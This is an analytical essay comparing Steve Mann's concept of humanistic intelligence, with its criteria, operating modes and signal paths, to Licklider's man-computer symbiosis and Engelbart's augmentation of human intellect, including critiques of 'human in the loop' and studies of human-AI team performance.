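# Steve Mann's humanistic intelligence compared with the ideas of Licklider, Engelbart and Minsky

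## What Mann means by humanistic intelligence

Steve Mann, a Canadian engineer born in 1962, uses the term humanistic intelligence for intelligence that arises when a person is part of the feedback loop of a computation, typically through a computer worn on the body. J.C.R. Licklider (1915–1990), an American psychologist, proposed a close partnership between people and computers in 1960 and called it man-computer symbiosis. Douglas Engelbart (1925–2013), an American engineer, published a framework for augmenting human intellect in 1962. Marvin Minsky (1927–2016), one of the founders of artificial intelligence, built up the field at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where Mann took his doctorate in 1997.

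In a feedback loop, a system senses the result of its last action and uses it to adjust the next one, as when a cyclist sees the bicycle drift and turns the handlebars. A wearable computer stays on the body and never fully switches off, so its wearer can use it while walking or talking to someone. Intelligence amplification means using machines to raise people's effective intelligence, as opposed to building machines that are intelligent on their own. Mann described his first goal as closely related to intelligence amplification, and he added conditions on how the person and the machine must fit together.

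### Three criteria and a definition

Mann, in *Personal Imaging* (1997), his doctoral thesis, characterized humanistic intelligence by three criteria, which he named ephemeral, eudaemonic and existential.

The ephemeral criterion requires the machine to respond so quickly that its help feels like the wearer's own capability. Mann compared this with how the brain controls the hands. A child needs years to master them, but the way they are controlled never changes and they respond without delay. He likewise wanted an interface that stays constant for years and has no perceptible lag, even if people might need a long time to learn it.

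Under the eudaemonic criterion (from the Greek for well-being), the machine should be comfortable enough for wearers to regard it as part of themselves, and other people should not perceive it as a separate object. Mann's test case is a department store that asks customers to leave their bags at the counter. Customers would have to leave a computer in a briefcase there, but could take one in a jacket into the store.

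Under the existential criterion, the machine should give the wearer as much control as is reasonably practical and keep the wearer informed of what it is doing. Mann's counter-example is a remotely operated device that inflicts pain on prisoners to make them obey. It sits on the body and reacts at once, so closeness and speed alone are not enough for humanistic intelligence.

Four years later, in *Wearable Computing* (2001), which introduced a journal's special issue on the subject, Mann defined humanistic intelligence as intelligence that comes from having a person inside a computer's feedback loop, where person and computer are "inextricably intertwined". He asked readers to think of the computer as a "second brain" and of its sensors as extra senses. He also claimed that the person uses the computer as a peripheral (an attached device, such as a keyboard or a printer) and that the computer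 uses the person's mind and body as a peripheral too.

*Humanistic Intelligence*, Mann's essay for the Ars Electronica festival of September 1997, describes two devices that illustrate this. The first, a radar set in his clothing, drove vibrating pads against his back and so acted as an extra sense organ. He felt a person approaching from behind as a faint pressure at 20 or 30 metres and a stronger one at 10. The second used signals from his body as input to the computer, which divided his heart rate by his footstep rate. Mann reasoned that a robbery makes the heart race while the feet stop, so a high quotient was treated as a rough sign of distress and could open a channel to friends.

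Neither machine is intelligent by itself, and Mann's concept does not require it to be. In the photographic system that takes up most of the thesis, the computer may be "relatively un-intelligent" because the operator supplies the high-level judgment. "Intelligence" in his term therefore refers to the person and computer together. His definition does not include a way to measure that intelligence, so a claim that a pair is more intelligent than its members needs separate evidence.

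### Operating modes and signal paths

The 2001 text describes three modes in which such a device operates. In the constancy mode, it is always ready. Mann distinguishes a device that merely keeps running from one whose inputs and outputs are always within reach. A calculator left on in a pocket only keeps running, and a wristwatch is a borderline case because its owner has to turn the wrist to read it. A constantly ready device can do things that one taken out on demand cannot. Mann's *Mediated Reality* gives the example of a shopper who pays for a $7 item with a $20 bill and receives $3 in change. The wearable camera always holds the last five minutes, so the shopper can start recording after noticing the mistake and still have the payment on record.

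In the augmentation mode, Mann assumes that computing is not the wearer's main task. The wearer might be walking down a corridor or a flight of stairs, so the computer has to help without distracting. In the mediation mode, the computer sits between the wearer and the world and can alter what passes in either direction. It might replace a billboard with a picture of a waterfall, which Mann calls protecting solitude, or limit the information that leaves the wearer, which he calls privacy. Both modes include constancy.

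Six signal paths connect the person, the computer and their surroundings, and each defines an attribute that the device should have.

| Attribute | Path of the signal | What it asks of the device |
|---|---|---|
| Unmonopolizing | Surroundings to person | It does not cut the wearer off from the world |
| Unrestrictive | Person to surroundings | The wearer can do other things, such as jog while typing |
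| Observable | Computer to person | The wearer can perceive its output almost constantly |
| Controllable | Person to computer | The wearer can take over at any time |
| Attentive | Surroundings to computer | It senses the environment through several channels |
| Communicative | Computer to surroundings | The wearer can use it to reach others or make expressive media |

Mann had both lists by 1998. Cyborg Anthro Wiki's *Mann's Operational Modes of Wearable Computing* reproduces them from his definition of a wearable computer. The same wiki's *Wearable Computing* traces that definition to a keynote he gave in May of that year. In this earlier version, the device should also be "assertive", meaning that it resists other people's requests to remove it if the wearer wants it to.

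### The camcorder and the light switch

The observable and controllable paths matter most, because only they connect the person directly to the machine. Mann's example of a device that gets both right is an automatic camcorder with an electronic viewfinder and a full manual override. The camera sets the exposure, and the viewfinder displays the scene at that exposure. If a face looks too dark against a window, the operator sees this at once, turns the exposure up by hand, and judges the new result in the viewfinder.

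The camera still makes most of the decisions, which Mann welcomes because it frees the operator to think about composition. He objects only to "theft of control", the removal of control from a user who wants more of it. The operator needs the viewfinder to see when the camera is making a mistake and the override to correct it.

Mann's example of failure is the art installation *Digital Lightswitch*, dated 2013 in his 2016 paper *Surveillance (oversight), Sousveillance (undersight), and Metaveillance (seeing sight itself)*. Pressing a button turns a lamp on, and pressing it again turns the lamp off. Mann added a random delay of 3 to 5 seconds and made the system lose about 10 per cent of the presses. A visitor presses the button, sees no change, and presses again, which often cancels the first command before the lamp has come on.

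A visitor who presses once and waits will turn the lamp on 90 per cent of the time. A visitor who sees no response will naturally press again, and the lamp will then end up off 82 per cent of the time. If the losses are independent, both presses arrive 81 per cent of the time and both are lost 1 per cent of the time, and either outcome leaves the lamp off. Mann identifies the problem as a missing observability path. A small indicator that lit up whenever the system received a press would prevent much of the confusion, even with the delay left in place. The lost presses are also a fault in the control path, although his diagram shows that path as intact.

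Controllability and observability are terms from control theory, the mathematics of steering systems through their inputs. Their exact meanings there go back to Rudolf Kalman's work around 1960. Suppose a system has an input u, a state x that changes according to dx/dt = Ax + Bu, and an output y = Cx. The system is controllable if some input can bring it from any state to any other in finite time. It is observable if its inputs and outputs over a finite time are enough to determine its starting state. With n state variables, the system is controllable exactly when the matrix [B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B] has rank n, and observable exactly when the matrix that stacks C, CA, …, CAⁿ⁻¹ has rank n. Each property either holds or fails, and neither definition takes into account how long the process takes, as long as the time is finite.

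Mann borrows the terms loosely. The faulty light switch nearly meets the formal definitions in spirit, because a patient visitor who knows about the delay can press, wait five seconds, look at the lamp and press again if necessary, and will almost surely get the light they want. It fails Mann's standard because he cares about what a person can perceive and do immediately. He keeps the direction of the two signals but replaces the exact test with "reasonably practical". That is sensible advice for designers, but it sets no threshold, so two people could disagree about whether a given device meets it.

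The 2016 paper stretches the words further. It says that humanistic intelligence rests on control theory, then equates controllability with the machine watching the user and observability with the user watching the machine. A machine must sense a button press to act on it, but a shop's security camera senses customers all day without giving them any control over it, so being sensed is at most a precondition of control. The 2001 wording, under which the user can "manually override the automation", is stronger and more useful. Its example is a Halt button for a user who accidentally presses Enter with 50 documents highlighted, so that the computer starts to open them all.

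### Smart people and smart rooms

The link between control and watching comes from Mann's politics as much as from his engineering. The 1997 essay begins with surveillance cameras in city streets and stores, whose owners record everyone and often forbid others to record. Mann contrasts "smart rooms", smart floors and smart toilets with "smart people", who carry the sensors and the computing themselves. He takes the principle of self-determination from existential philosophy and self-actualization from humanistic psychology, which also helps explain the word "humanistic".

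In *University of Toronto WearComp Linux Project*, Mann complains that someone other than the occupant designs a smart room, and that the occupant often cannot find out what it senses or where the data go. He quotes a patent for an automatic urinal that places the sensor where most users will not notice it. He proposes instead a computer that the wearer owns, operates and controls, with source code that anyone may read. In terms of the signal paths, a smart room can be highly attentive to its occupant without being observable or controllable by that person.

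Sousveillance, Mann's later word for watching from below, extends the same demand from the wearer's machine to the institutions around the wearer. If a store films its customers, they should be able to film the store. Privacy also matters because the second brain holds what its wearer has seen. In 1997 Mann wanted it to have the same protection against forced self-incrimination as the first brain, and he proposed encrypting recordings with the keys of trusted friends so that he could not unlock them himself under duress. The 2001 text adds a technical reason for wearing the machine. A desktop computer is easiest to compromise in the gap between it and its user, and a device that rarely leaves the body narrows that gap.

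These arguments protect the wearer more than they protect other people. In *All Reality*, Mann, Furness and colleagues (2018) acknowledge that cameras in such devices affect the privacy of people who do not use them. Mann usually replies that recording by both sides makes both accountable. That works for a customer facing a department store, but much less well for a passer-by who carries no camera and never agreed to take part.

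### The objection to "human in the loop"

Since Mann first wrote, the phrase "human in the loop" has become a standard reassurance about automated decisions. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that it often describes no real control. Their argument depends on two meanings of "loop". Keeping a colleague in the loop means passing on information without expecting them to act. In a control loop, signals go from sensors to a controller, which sends instructions back to actuators, so the path returns to where it began.

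Robots and aircraft have loops of the second kind, and a person can be part of them. Wilson and colleagues think a system that sorts patients or scores applicants has no such loop, because its information comes from many places and the decision does not routinely flow back to them. The label "human in the loop" can still have legal effects. European data protection law gives people certain rights when a decision is based solely on automated processing, so the nominal presence of a human may remove a safeguard. Wilson and colleagues would rather ask who is involved, what they can see, when they can intervene and whether the intervention has any effect.

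The charge largely doesn't apply to Mann's own devices, because the camcorder and the radar vest feed sensor data back to the person who acts on it. His two conditions also closely match two of the proposed questions. Observability concerns what the person can see, and controllability concerns when the person can step in. If a clerk reviews a machine's recommendations on benefit claims, an override button that changes nothing fails on controllability, and a screen that gives a score with no sign of how the machine reached it fails on observability. Applying the conditions would expose the emptiest uses of the phrase.

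They would not expose all of them. A clerk with a clear screen and a working override may still approve everything for lack of time or confidence, because Mann's conditions describe the apparatus and include little about the person's capacity to use it. With Mann's devices, the person who controls the machine also lives with the results, which is why self-determination makes sense as the aim. In the benefits office, the clerk controls the machine but the results fall on the claimant, who can neither observe nor control anything.

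Mann expects synergy from joining people and machines with different strengths. Wilson and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and others of more than a hundred studies, in which combinations of humans and AI did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. The combinations showed losses on decision tasks and gains on creative ones, and they also did worse where the AI was stronger than the human to begin with. The review doesn't undermine Mann's best case, photography, which is a creative task, but it doesn't support a general claim that people and machines do better together than either does alone. As machines improve, the case for keeping a person in control will have to rest more on the value of self-determination than on performance.

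### When the idea dates from

In 2001 Mann wrote that the framework originated in Canada in the 1970s and early 1980s, and that he had formulated the ideas "some 30 years ago", which would be about 1971. The library record for his *Personal imaging* (1997) lists his birth year as 1962, so he would have been eight or nine.

The thesis, submitted on August 8, 1997, appears to be the earliest dated text that defines the term. In it, Mann presents humanistic intelligence as a "new philosophical framework for computing", which is hard to reconcile with an origin a quarter of a century earlier. In a forum post written shortly before the September festival, preserved as Ars Electronica's *Humanistic Intelligence (HI)*, he repeats the three criteria and refers to the thesis as recent.

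Mann was developing these ideas shortly before he named them. In *'Eudaemonic Eye'* (1997), a conference demonstration, he refers to "existential computing" and to removing the boundary between human and computer. *Existech/Existential Technology* (1997), an artist's statement he wrote before graduating, already lists ephemeral, eudaemonic and existential as characteristics of his wearable computer. Neither text uses the term humanistic intelligence.

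The evidence for an early date is stronger for the hardware than for the theory. The thesis includes photographs of a body-worn system that Mann dates to the 1970s, with a display from 1980, though he warns that such dates are imprecise because he kept rebuilding the equipment. Mann's *Beyond Wearable Computing* (1998) still applies the dates 1970s and early 1980s to the apparatus, while the 2001 article applies them to the framework. The 2018 paper attributes a photograph of radio waves to a wearable computer in July 1974, when Mann was eleven or twelve. He may well have built such devices as a boy and developed the theory from them later, but the dated record of the theory begins in 1997.

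### Extended intelligence in AI eyeglasses

Mann has since applied the idea to eyewear that runs artificial intelligence. In *Advancing Technology for Humanity and Earth (+Water+Air)*, Mann, Cooper and colleagues (2024) use "extended intelligence" to mean AI combined with extended reality, their umbrella term for technology that joins the physical, virtual and social worlds. They describe glasses that warn a building worker of an unstable structure, and glasses that match irregularities in a patient's heartbeat with what the outward-facing cameras recorded at the time. The second device builds on the distress detector of 1997. The paper argues for such products more than it tests them, and one co-author, Paul Travers, founded Vuzix, whose swimming display it features.

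The six signal paths return as six properties that technology ought to have. The one substantive change is to "controllable", which now means that the technology senses people in a way that serves them and their environment. That wording follows the 2016 paper and no longer includes the right to override. A machine that serves its wearer well could meet the new condition even if it never lets the wearer take over.

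Machine learning also makes the older conditions harder to meet. In an interview with the Computer History Museum (2019), Mann described glasses that learn what the wearer wants to see and adapt, "so that you don't need to do anything". In 2001 he had asked for a constant interface that was simple enough not to confuse the user, kept cause and effect visible, and let the user learn from it over years. An interface that keeps adapting is hard to keep constant, and the wearer may struggle to tell why the view has changed.

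The survey *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (2026) describes smart glasses changing from wearable displays into platforms that sense, understand and act. A viewfinder shows the user what the camera has already done, which is enough when the user can retake the picture. Glasses that send a message or make a payment would have to show what they are about to do, early enough for the wearer to stop them.

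## Licklider's man-computer symbiosis compared with Mann's idea

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, published thirty-seven years before Mann's thesis, Licklider (1960) proposed another way of joining a person and a computer. He took the word symbiosis from biology, using the fig tree as his example. Only one species of insect pollinates the tree, and its larva lives and feeds inside the tree's ovary, so the tree depends on the insect to reproduce and the insect depends on the tree for food. Licklider hoped that people and computers could become partners of this kind, but wrote that no such partnership existed yet.

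Licklider came to computers from psychoacoustics, the study of how people hear. According to *Ideological and Policy Origins of the Internet, 1957-1969*, he also belonged to a circle in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that met weekly under Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who wrote *Cybernetics*.

Licklider's first aim was to have computers help people formulate problems. In 1960, a computer followed a procedure that a programmer had fixed in advance, and if something unforeseen came up, it stopped until someone extended the program. This was good enough for problems the user already understood, but Licklider cared about problems that people can clarify only through trial and error, with the computer exposing flaws in their reasoning.

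Licklider's second aim was to think with a computer in real time. He imagined a battle that ends long before its commander gets an answer from the computer. The commander formulates a problem today and spends tomorrow with a programmer, and a week later the computer calculates for 47 seconds and prints 20 feet of numbers.

In Licklider's partnership, people would set the goals ("at least in the early years"), form hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. They would also handle rare situations that no program covered. Computers would turn hypotheses into models, test the models against data, plot graphs and do the other routine work between decisions. They might also do some diagnosis and pattern-matching, but in a "clearly secondary" role. Licklider divided the work this way because people are flexible but slow and imprecise, while computers are fast and accurate but limited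 by their programs.

Mann also wants the strengths of person and machine to complement each other, but he does not divide the work by type. His camcorder sets the exposure until the operator wants to do it, so the user can change the division of work at any time.

### A time study with one subject

Licklider's evidence that people needed such help came from his own work. In the spring and summer of 1957 he tried to record what he did during the hours he considered work, because he could find no comparable study of technical thinking. Keeping records soon became his main activity, and he gave up the detailed log he had planned. He concluded that he spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, by finding information, calculating, plotting graphs and teaching an assistant to plot them.

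For one job, Licklider had to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech against background noise. No two experimenters had measured the speech-to-noise ratio in the same way, so he spent several hours calculating to make their results comparable. He then needed only a few seconds to find the answer. He also admitted that he had often chosen what to attempt by whether the clerical work was feasible. If other researchers did the same, better machines would change which problems people take on as well as how quickly they solve them.

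Licklider's study of his own work is thin evidence. He was both the observer and the only subject, and he published neither the log nor a definition of his categories. He himself called the sampling inadequate and hoped, without much confidence, that he was not typical. The split between thinking and preparation is also debatable, since a person can notice things while plotting a graph.

Taken at face value, the figure implies that a person could do between six and seven times as much thinking in the same hours if machines did all the preparation instantly (1 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 6.7). In practice, the amount of preparation tends to grow as machines become more powerful. Foster (2007), in *Human-Machine Symbiosis, 50 Years On*, estimated that a computer could by then process Licklider's six datasets in seconds. He added that researchers would probably still struggle with incompatible formats and might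 have six million objects to deal with instead of six.

In his 1997 conference demonstration, Mann states that his interface is meant to recover personal space that invasive technology has taken away, not to increase productivity. Because his case does not depend on saving time, even a perfect time study would do little to support it, though it would support Licklider's argument.

### What stood in the way

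Licklider named five obstacles and suggested a way past each.

| Obstacle | The difficulty in 1960 | Licklider's suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Speed mismatch | A large computer was too fast and too costly to wait for one person | Time-sharing, in which many users share one machine |
| Memory hardware | Storing the technical literature would take billions of bits and perhaps billions of dollars | Store the data and references, and keep the books |
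| Memory organisation | Searching item by item was too slow | Retrieval by name and by pattern |
| Language | People think in goals, but computers needed exact steps | Programs that find their own steps, or ready-made routines that the user calls by name |
| Input and output | Most computers offered little better than an electric typewriter | Shared drawing surfaces, wall displays and speech |

Licklider singled out Edward Fredkin's "trie memory" as a way to organise memory. It stores a name one character at a time, and each character leads to the address of the next, so names that begin alike share a path. A user who looks for "Egan, J. P." and finds nothing can reach "Egan, James" in a step or two.

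Licklider thought language might be the most serious obstacle to symbiosis. People tell each other what to achieve, but they had to tell a computer every step. He observed that nobody leaves Boston for Los Angeles with the whole route written out. Instead, he wrote, paraphrasing Wiener, travellers keep reducing the amount by which they are "not yet in the smog".

Those travellers are in a feedback loop, and Licklider wanted a computer that could run such a loop towards a goal a person had set. Mann's idea shares this background in cybernetics, but his definition puts the person inside the loop.

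### Extension or partner

Licklider distinguished symbiosis from two other arrangements. The first is the "mechanically extended man", a term he took from J.D. North of Boulton Paul Aircraft. The person supplies the initiative, direction, integration and criterion, and the machine only extends the arm or the eye. The second consists of systems that engineers meant to automate fully but could not, leaving people to do the remaining jobs. Licklider suggested that North might call these "humanly extended machines". Rekimoto's *Homo Cyberneticus* (2019) likens the mechanically extended man to a person with a prosthetic leg or glasses, and remarks that the concept now leads towards cyborgs.

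Mann uses much the same vocabulary. In the festival essay, he writes of becoming intelligent "through prostheses of sorts" and describes his camera as a visual prosthetic. In the conference demonstration, he wants to "become" the computer rather than interface to it. The forum post preserved by Ars Electronica describes the machine as "a true extension of the mind and body". Read literally, these phrases describe a single organism with better equipment, which Licklider had excluded from symbiosis.

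Mann's best defence is the claim that the computer also uses the person as a peripheral. The EyeTap, eyewear that makes the eye work as both a camera and a display, partly supports this claim. Mann explains in the 2001 article that wearers look longer at whatever interests them, so the device measures those parts of the scene more thoroughly and emphasises them in its composite picture. The device follows the gaze of the wearer, whom Mann calls its "human host", and does not work out for itself what is important.

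The device therefore depends on the person, much as the insect depends on the tree. Licklider's symbiosis differs from the mechanical extensions he excludes because the computer contributes to the thinking, for instance by testing a hypothesis or suggesting a course of action. Dependence alone does not make the EyeTap symbiotic in this sense, since a telescope also depends on someone to point it. The EyeTap wearer supplies the direction and the criterion, as the operator of a mechanical extension does, but this does not settle the question either, because people also set the goals in Licklider's symbiosis.

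Some of Mann's devices do contribute in that way. In one version of his radar clothing, the radar also controls the picture from a rear-facing camera. Most things behind a walking person recede, so the processor looks for approaching objects and brightens their image according to how much attention it calculates they deserve. The wearer has not asked for the picture and may not know that anyone is there. Here the machine judges what is relevant, a task in which Licklider expected computers to remain secondary.

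The photographic system in the thesis, whose computer can be fairly unintelligent, is much closer to a mechanical extension than to symbiosis. Mann's definition includes both, so humanistic intelligence overlaps with symbiosis. But a system in which the human and computer each serve as a peripheral to the other is not necessarily symbiotic.

Licklider and Mann also differed on how the partnership should feel. Licklider wanted to think with a computer as he would with a colleague whose abilities supplemented his own. He expected that an analyst could hardly separate their contributions, but he still saw the person and the computer as two unlike things. Mann allowed the machine some intelligence but did not want it to show a "mind of its own" through delays or by taking control. In 2001 he preferred not to treat the wearer and computer as separate entities.

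A machine that works like a colleague can point out your mistakes, which helps you find flaws in an argument. A machine that feels like part of the body suits someone who needs to act without stopping to consult it.

### A shared machine and a private one

Licklider imagined a user who sits down to work on a problem. He predicted that within 10 or 15 years there would be "thinking centers" that combined a library with a shared computer, connected by communication lines to one another and to their users. At the desk, person and computer would draw on the same surface. The user might sketch a rough graph or write in block capitals, and the computer would replace each letter with neat type. Teams controlling vehicles together would share a wall display and also have smaller individual screens.

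Licklider expected some users to need the machine more than others. A company president would take up symbiosis only as a hobby, because business usually left time for briefings. A military commander might have only ten minutes to make a critical decision and could not take time away to learn to type, so speech recognition might be worth its cost. Licklider estimated that it would need a vocabulary of about 2,000 words, and reported that several organisations would gladly attempt this within five years.

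For Mann, computing is secondary to whatever else the user is doing, such as walking down the stairs or talking to someone. In his thesis, he compares a portable computer to an assistant whom the owner carries in a sealed trunk and lets out only for brief conversations. A desk terminal has the same drawback, since it receives no information about what happens to its user elsewhere. In their paper on AI eyeglasses, Mann and colleagues still contrast wearable technology with large indoor installations and virtual reality for seated users.

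Licklider and Mann both wanted computers to respond in real time, but they differed on how much of the user's attention a computer could take up. Licklider's user has sat down to think and can give the computer full attention, which is better for work such as comparing six sets of experimental results. Mann's computer has to leave most of the user's attention free, so it is better for noticing a person approaching from behind.

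The two ideas also differ on who owns the computer. Licklider mentions arrangements to stop users of a shared machine from damaging one another's programs, but he does not discuss what its operator could learn about them. Mann treats that as a central question. His 1997 demonstration contrasts his own equipment with "employer-owned technology", such as a wearable repair manual for soldiers that has only a knob and a button. By that standard, smart glasses that send their pictures to a company's servers fall short even though they are worn on the body, because the wearer is still using a shared computer that someone else operates, as in Licklider's proposal.

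### How long the partnership would last

Licklider did not expect symbiosis to be permanent. He thought machines might eventually outdo the brain at most of what people then considered exclusively human, and he was willing to concede the distant future to them rather than argue with "(other) enthusiasts for artificial intelligence". By writing "(other)", he included himself among the enthusiasts. He could already point to Herbert Gelernter's geometry program, which proved theorems about as fast as Brooklyn high school students and made similar mistakes.

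A study group on Air Force research had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. Licklider worked back from that date and allowed five years to develop symbiosis and 15 to use it. He added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500", but that those years should be the most creative in human history. Karpathy (2023), in *Licklider 1960*, takes him to mean that the period might be transient but long enough to be worth thinking about. The 1980 estimate proved far too early, and the range of 10 to 500 years is so wide that it is hard to prove wrong.

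A more useful test compares the partnership with the machine alone on one kind of work. *Roots and Requirements for Collaborative AIs* (2023) credits Licklider with the view that partnerships would outperform both people and computers working alone. In his own summary, Licklider claimed only that partnerships would perform intellectual operations much more effectively than a person alone.

In the 2025 study *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues asked 92 doctors how they would manage a set of written cases. Doctors who used the language model GPT-4 scored about 6.5 percentage points higher than doctors with conventional resources, but no better than GPT-4 alone. This supports Licklider's claim that a person working with a computer would outperform a person alone, but not the stronger claim that the pair would also outperform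 the computer alone.

The second result is worse for the partnership between people and computers. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave medical scenarios to 1,298 members of the British public. Language models working alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5 per cent, which was no better than a control group. Both used ordinary English, so the language barrier, which Licklider feared most, had largely gone. The partnership still failed, partly because people left out details that the model needed.

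These results suggest that the interim stage can end at different times for different tasks. Both studies set problems that were already formulated, so they don't test Licklider's first aim, which was to help people find the right question. He thought symbiosis unnecessary where the user could think a problem through in advance. Newer models are stronger than the ones in these studies, though, which raises the standard any partnership has to beat.

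Licklider's main reason for partnership no longer applies once a machine does a task better alone. Mann's idea has no comparable end date because his aim, self-determination, does not depend on performance.

### Licklider's funding and the question of Mann's debt

In October 1962 Licklider became the first head of the Information Processing Techniques Office at the Advanced Research Projects Agency, part of the US Department of Defense. There he could fund the kind of research his paper had called for. His office funded Project MAC, which began at MIT in 1963. The project worked on time-sharing and included Minsky's artificial intelligence group. The office also supported Engelbart's group at the Stanford Research Institute from 1963.

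Licklider's support for both Engelbart and Minsky was consistent with his 1960 paper. Engelbart was building tools for people to think with during the interim the paper described, when people and computers would work together. Progress in artificial intelligence, Minsky's field, would help determine how long that interim lasted. Both men also stood to gain from computers that responded at once.

The historian Paul Edwards, quoted in *Ideological and Policy Origins of the Internet, 1957-1969*, describes Licklider's paper as the "universally cited" founding statement of the movement for time-shared, interactive computing. Mann's early texts on humanistic intelligence, however, do not cite it. The thesis's 130-entry bibliography lists Minsky, the engineer Vannevar Bush, and Manfred Clynes and Nathan Kline, who introduced the word "cyborg", but not Licklider. The 1997 conference demonstration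 does not cite him, and the festival essay does not name him among the people who influenced Mann. The 2001 article cites Engelbart but not Licklider.

Mann may still have met the idea through colleagues. *wearable computers as intelligent agents*, a paper on Thad Starner's website, quotes Licklider's hope that brains and computers would be coupled "very tightly" and applies it to wearable computers. Starner worked with Mann at MIT, and Mann names him as an influence in the festival essay. Mann could plausibly have learned of the idea this way, but nothing in these texts shows that he did. On this evidence, the two ideas are similar, but no direct debt to Licklider can be shown.

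## Engelbart's augmentation of human intellect compared with Mann's idea

Mann's 2001 article compares humanistic intelligence directly with Engelbart's work. In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (October 1962), a report for the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research, Engelbart defined augmentation as increasing a person's ability to approach, understand and solve complex problems. The person might work faster, or might solve a problem that had seemed insoluble. Engelbart had in mind diplomats, lawyers, scientists and designers, whether their problems lasted twenty minutes or twenty years.

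Engelbart wanted to improve a whole way of working, not to devise "isolated clever tricks". Hunches and trial and error would have their place in it beside good notation and electronic equipment. He thought people were probably held back by their means of applying their intelligence, which engineers could redesign, rather than by the intelligence itself.

### The person as part of a system

Engelbart proposed redesigning what he called the H-LAM/T system, a Human using Language, Artifacts and Methodology in which he is Trained. The right-hand column below applies his scheme to Mann's camcorder.

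| Part | What Engelbart meant by it | In the camcorder example |
|---|---|---|
| Language | The concepts a person uses to model the world, and the symbols for them | The idea of exposure and a word for it |
| Artifacts | Physical objects, including those for handling symbols | The camera, its viewfinder and its override |
| Methodology | The procedures and strategies a person works by | Look at the face, correct the exposure, look again |
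| Training | The practice that makes the other three usable | Experience in judging pictures by eye |

Mann's definition mentions only the person and the computer. But an operator who doesn't understand exposure would see a dark face in the viewfinder and not know which control to turn. A similar lack of know-how may explain why the benefits clerk approves everything despite having good equipment. In Engelbart's scheme, the clerk may lack training or a method for checking, and an employer could supply both.

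Engelbart saw every task as a hierarchy of smaller ones. To issue a memo, someone has to plan it, develop the content, compose the text, produce copies and distribute them. Some processes happen entirely inside the person, some happen entirely inside the artifact, and composite processes combine the two. A writer can plan and compose a short memo mentally but needs at least pencil and paper at every stage of a complicated one. An "executive" capability chooses the steps and their order.

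A change low in Engelbart's hierarchy can reorganise what lies above it. Engelbart imagined a typewriter that prints specially coded characters, with a stylus that can read them. When the writer passes the stylus over a printed line, the machine types the same words again. This makes drafts easy to rearrange, so the writer can write ideas down in any order and sort them out later. It then becomes worthwhile to keep files of notes for reuse, which makes more complex procedures practical.

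Engelbart at first rejected the term intelligence amplification, which he credited to the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, because he was not trying to make people more intelligent. He later accepted it, taking the amplified intelligence to belong to the whole H-LAM/T system. This is his closest agreement with Mann, who also attributes the intelligence to person and computer together, and Engelbart wrote it down 35 years before Mann's thesis. Engelbart's idea is broader because it does not require a computer, and it counts anyone who can write with a pencil as already augmented.

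### The brick and the pencil

The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf argued that the structure of a culture's language limits that culture's view of the world. Engelbart added a "Neo-Whorfian" hypothesis that the means by which people handle symbols outside their heads directly affect both their language and their capacity for intellectual work. For example, a shepherd who can count to 27 doesn't need to remember what each sheep looks like. Writing lets people handle more symbols than they can keep in mind, and Engelbart expected computers that rearrange symbols on a screen to be the next stage.

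Engelbart found it easier to study the effect by making a tool worse. He fastened a pencil to a brick and compared writing with it to ordinary handwriting and typing. The brick made writing slower and less precise, and anyone who hurried had to write larger. Writing the passage twice tired an untrained hand and arm.

Engelbart then asked what would have happened if people had never had a better pencil. Calculations and long written arguments would have taken more effort, so fewer people would have experimented with complicated ideas. Commerce and government would have kept records differently, and society would have developed differently as a result. Even the written symbols would probably have changed, to save movement.

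The experiment supports only the claim that a clumsy tool slows writing. The rest of the argument is conjecture, and Engelbart claimed only a little intuitive support for his hypothesis. People with brick-sized pencils might have relied more on memory, or on beads and counters. The harm from a worse tool also does not prove an equal benefit from a better one, since a faster typewriter does not necessarily produce better arguments. The example is more convincing as advice to designers, who should ask which tasks a tool makes worth attempting as well as how much time it saves. Licklider had already admitted that he chose problems by how much clerical work they involved.

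### The architect and the clerk

To show what a computer might add, Engelbart described an architect at a screen about three feet on each side, with a pointer and a small keyboard. The architect calls the computer a "clerk". He enters an excavation, a floor slab and walls, and the screen redraws the building each time. The clerk calculates that one window will reflect sunlight onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. It also traces the future occupants' daily routines to find where they will get in one another's way. The architect can store the design with the reasoning behind it, and a colleague or client can load both into another clerk and add notes.

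Engelbart's architect acts, sees the result and adjusts, so he is part of a computation's feedback loop. He might therefore fit the wording of Mann's definition of humanistic intelligence, but Mann's operating modes exclude him, because his computer "clerk" stays at the desk and using the computer is his main task.

### What Mann wrote about Engelbart in 2001

Mann called his framework "in many ways similar" to Engelbart's vision. He cited Engelbart's 1962 report and a book chapter taken from it, *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (1963). The chapter keeps the H-LAM/T system and the Neo-Whorfian hypothesis but leaves out the examples of the brick and the architect. According to Mann, his framework differs by moving the tools of augmented intelligence and communication directly onto the body. He expected this closeness to let the feedback loop develop and to produce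 applications that augment and mediate the senses.

Mann wrote that his framework arose in Canada in the 1970s and early 1980s and that Engelbart's vision arose in the 1940s, which presents them as parallel. He did not say that he got the idea from Engelbart. The dated record of Mann's theory begins only in 1997, so it cannot confirm that he worked independently. The 2001 citations show that he knew of Engelbart by then, but not that he borrowed from him.

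Engelbart and Mann share a documented source, Vannevar Bush. Mann's thesis lists Bush in its bibliography, and Engelbart reprinted the last two pages of Bush's 1945 article, which describe the memex, an imagined desk that stores and links documents. Engelbart was most interested in the links. Bush also proposed a miniature camera, always available to record whatever its owner finds interesting, which is much closer to Mann's work.

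Mann's account of Engelbart is harder to support from the texts he cites. He says that Engelbart had his vision in the 1940s, as a radar engineer, when he realised that a radar screen could also display letters and graphics. Neither text mentions radar or dates the vision. In 1962 Engelbart had been using a system of notched index cards for eight years, so he began in about 1954. Mann may have taken the 1940s date from another source.

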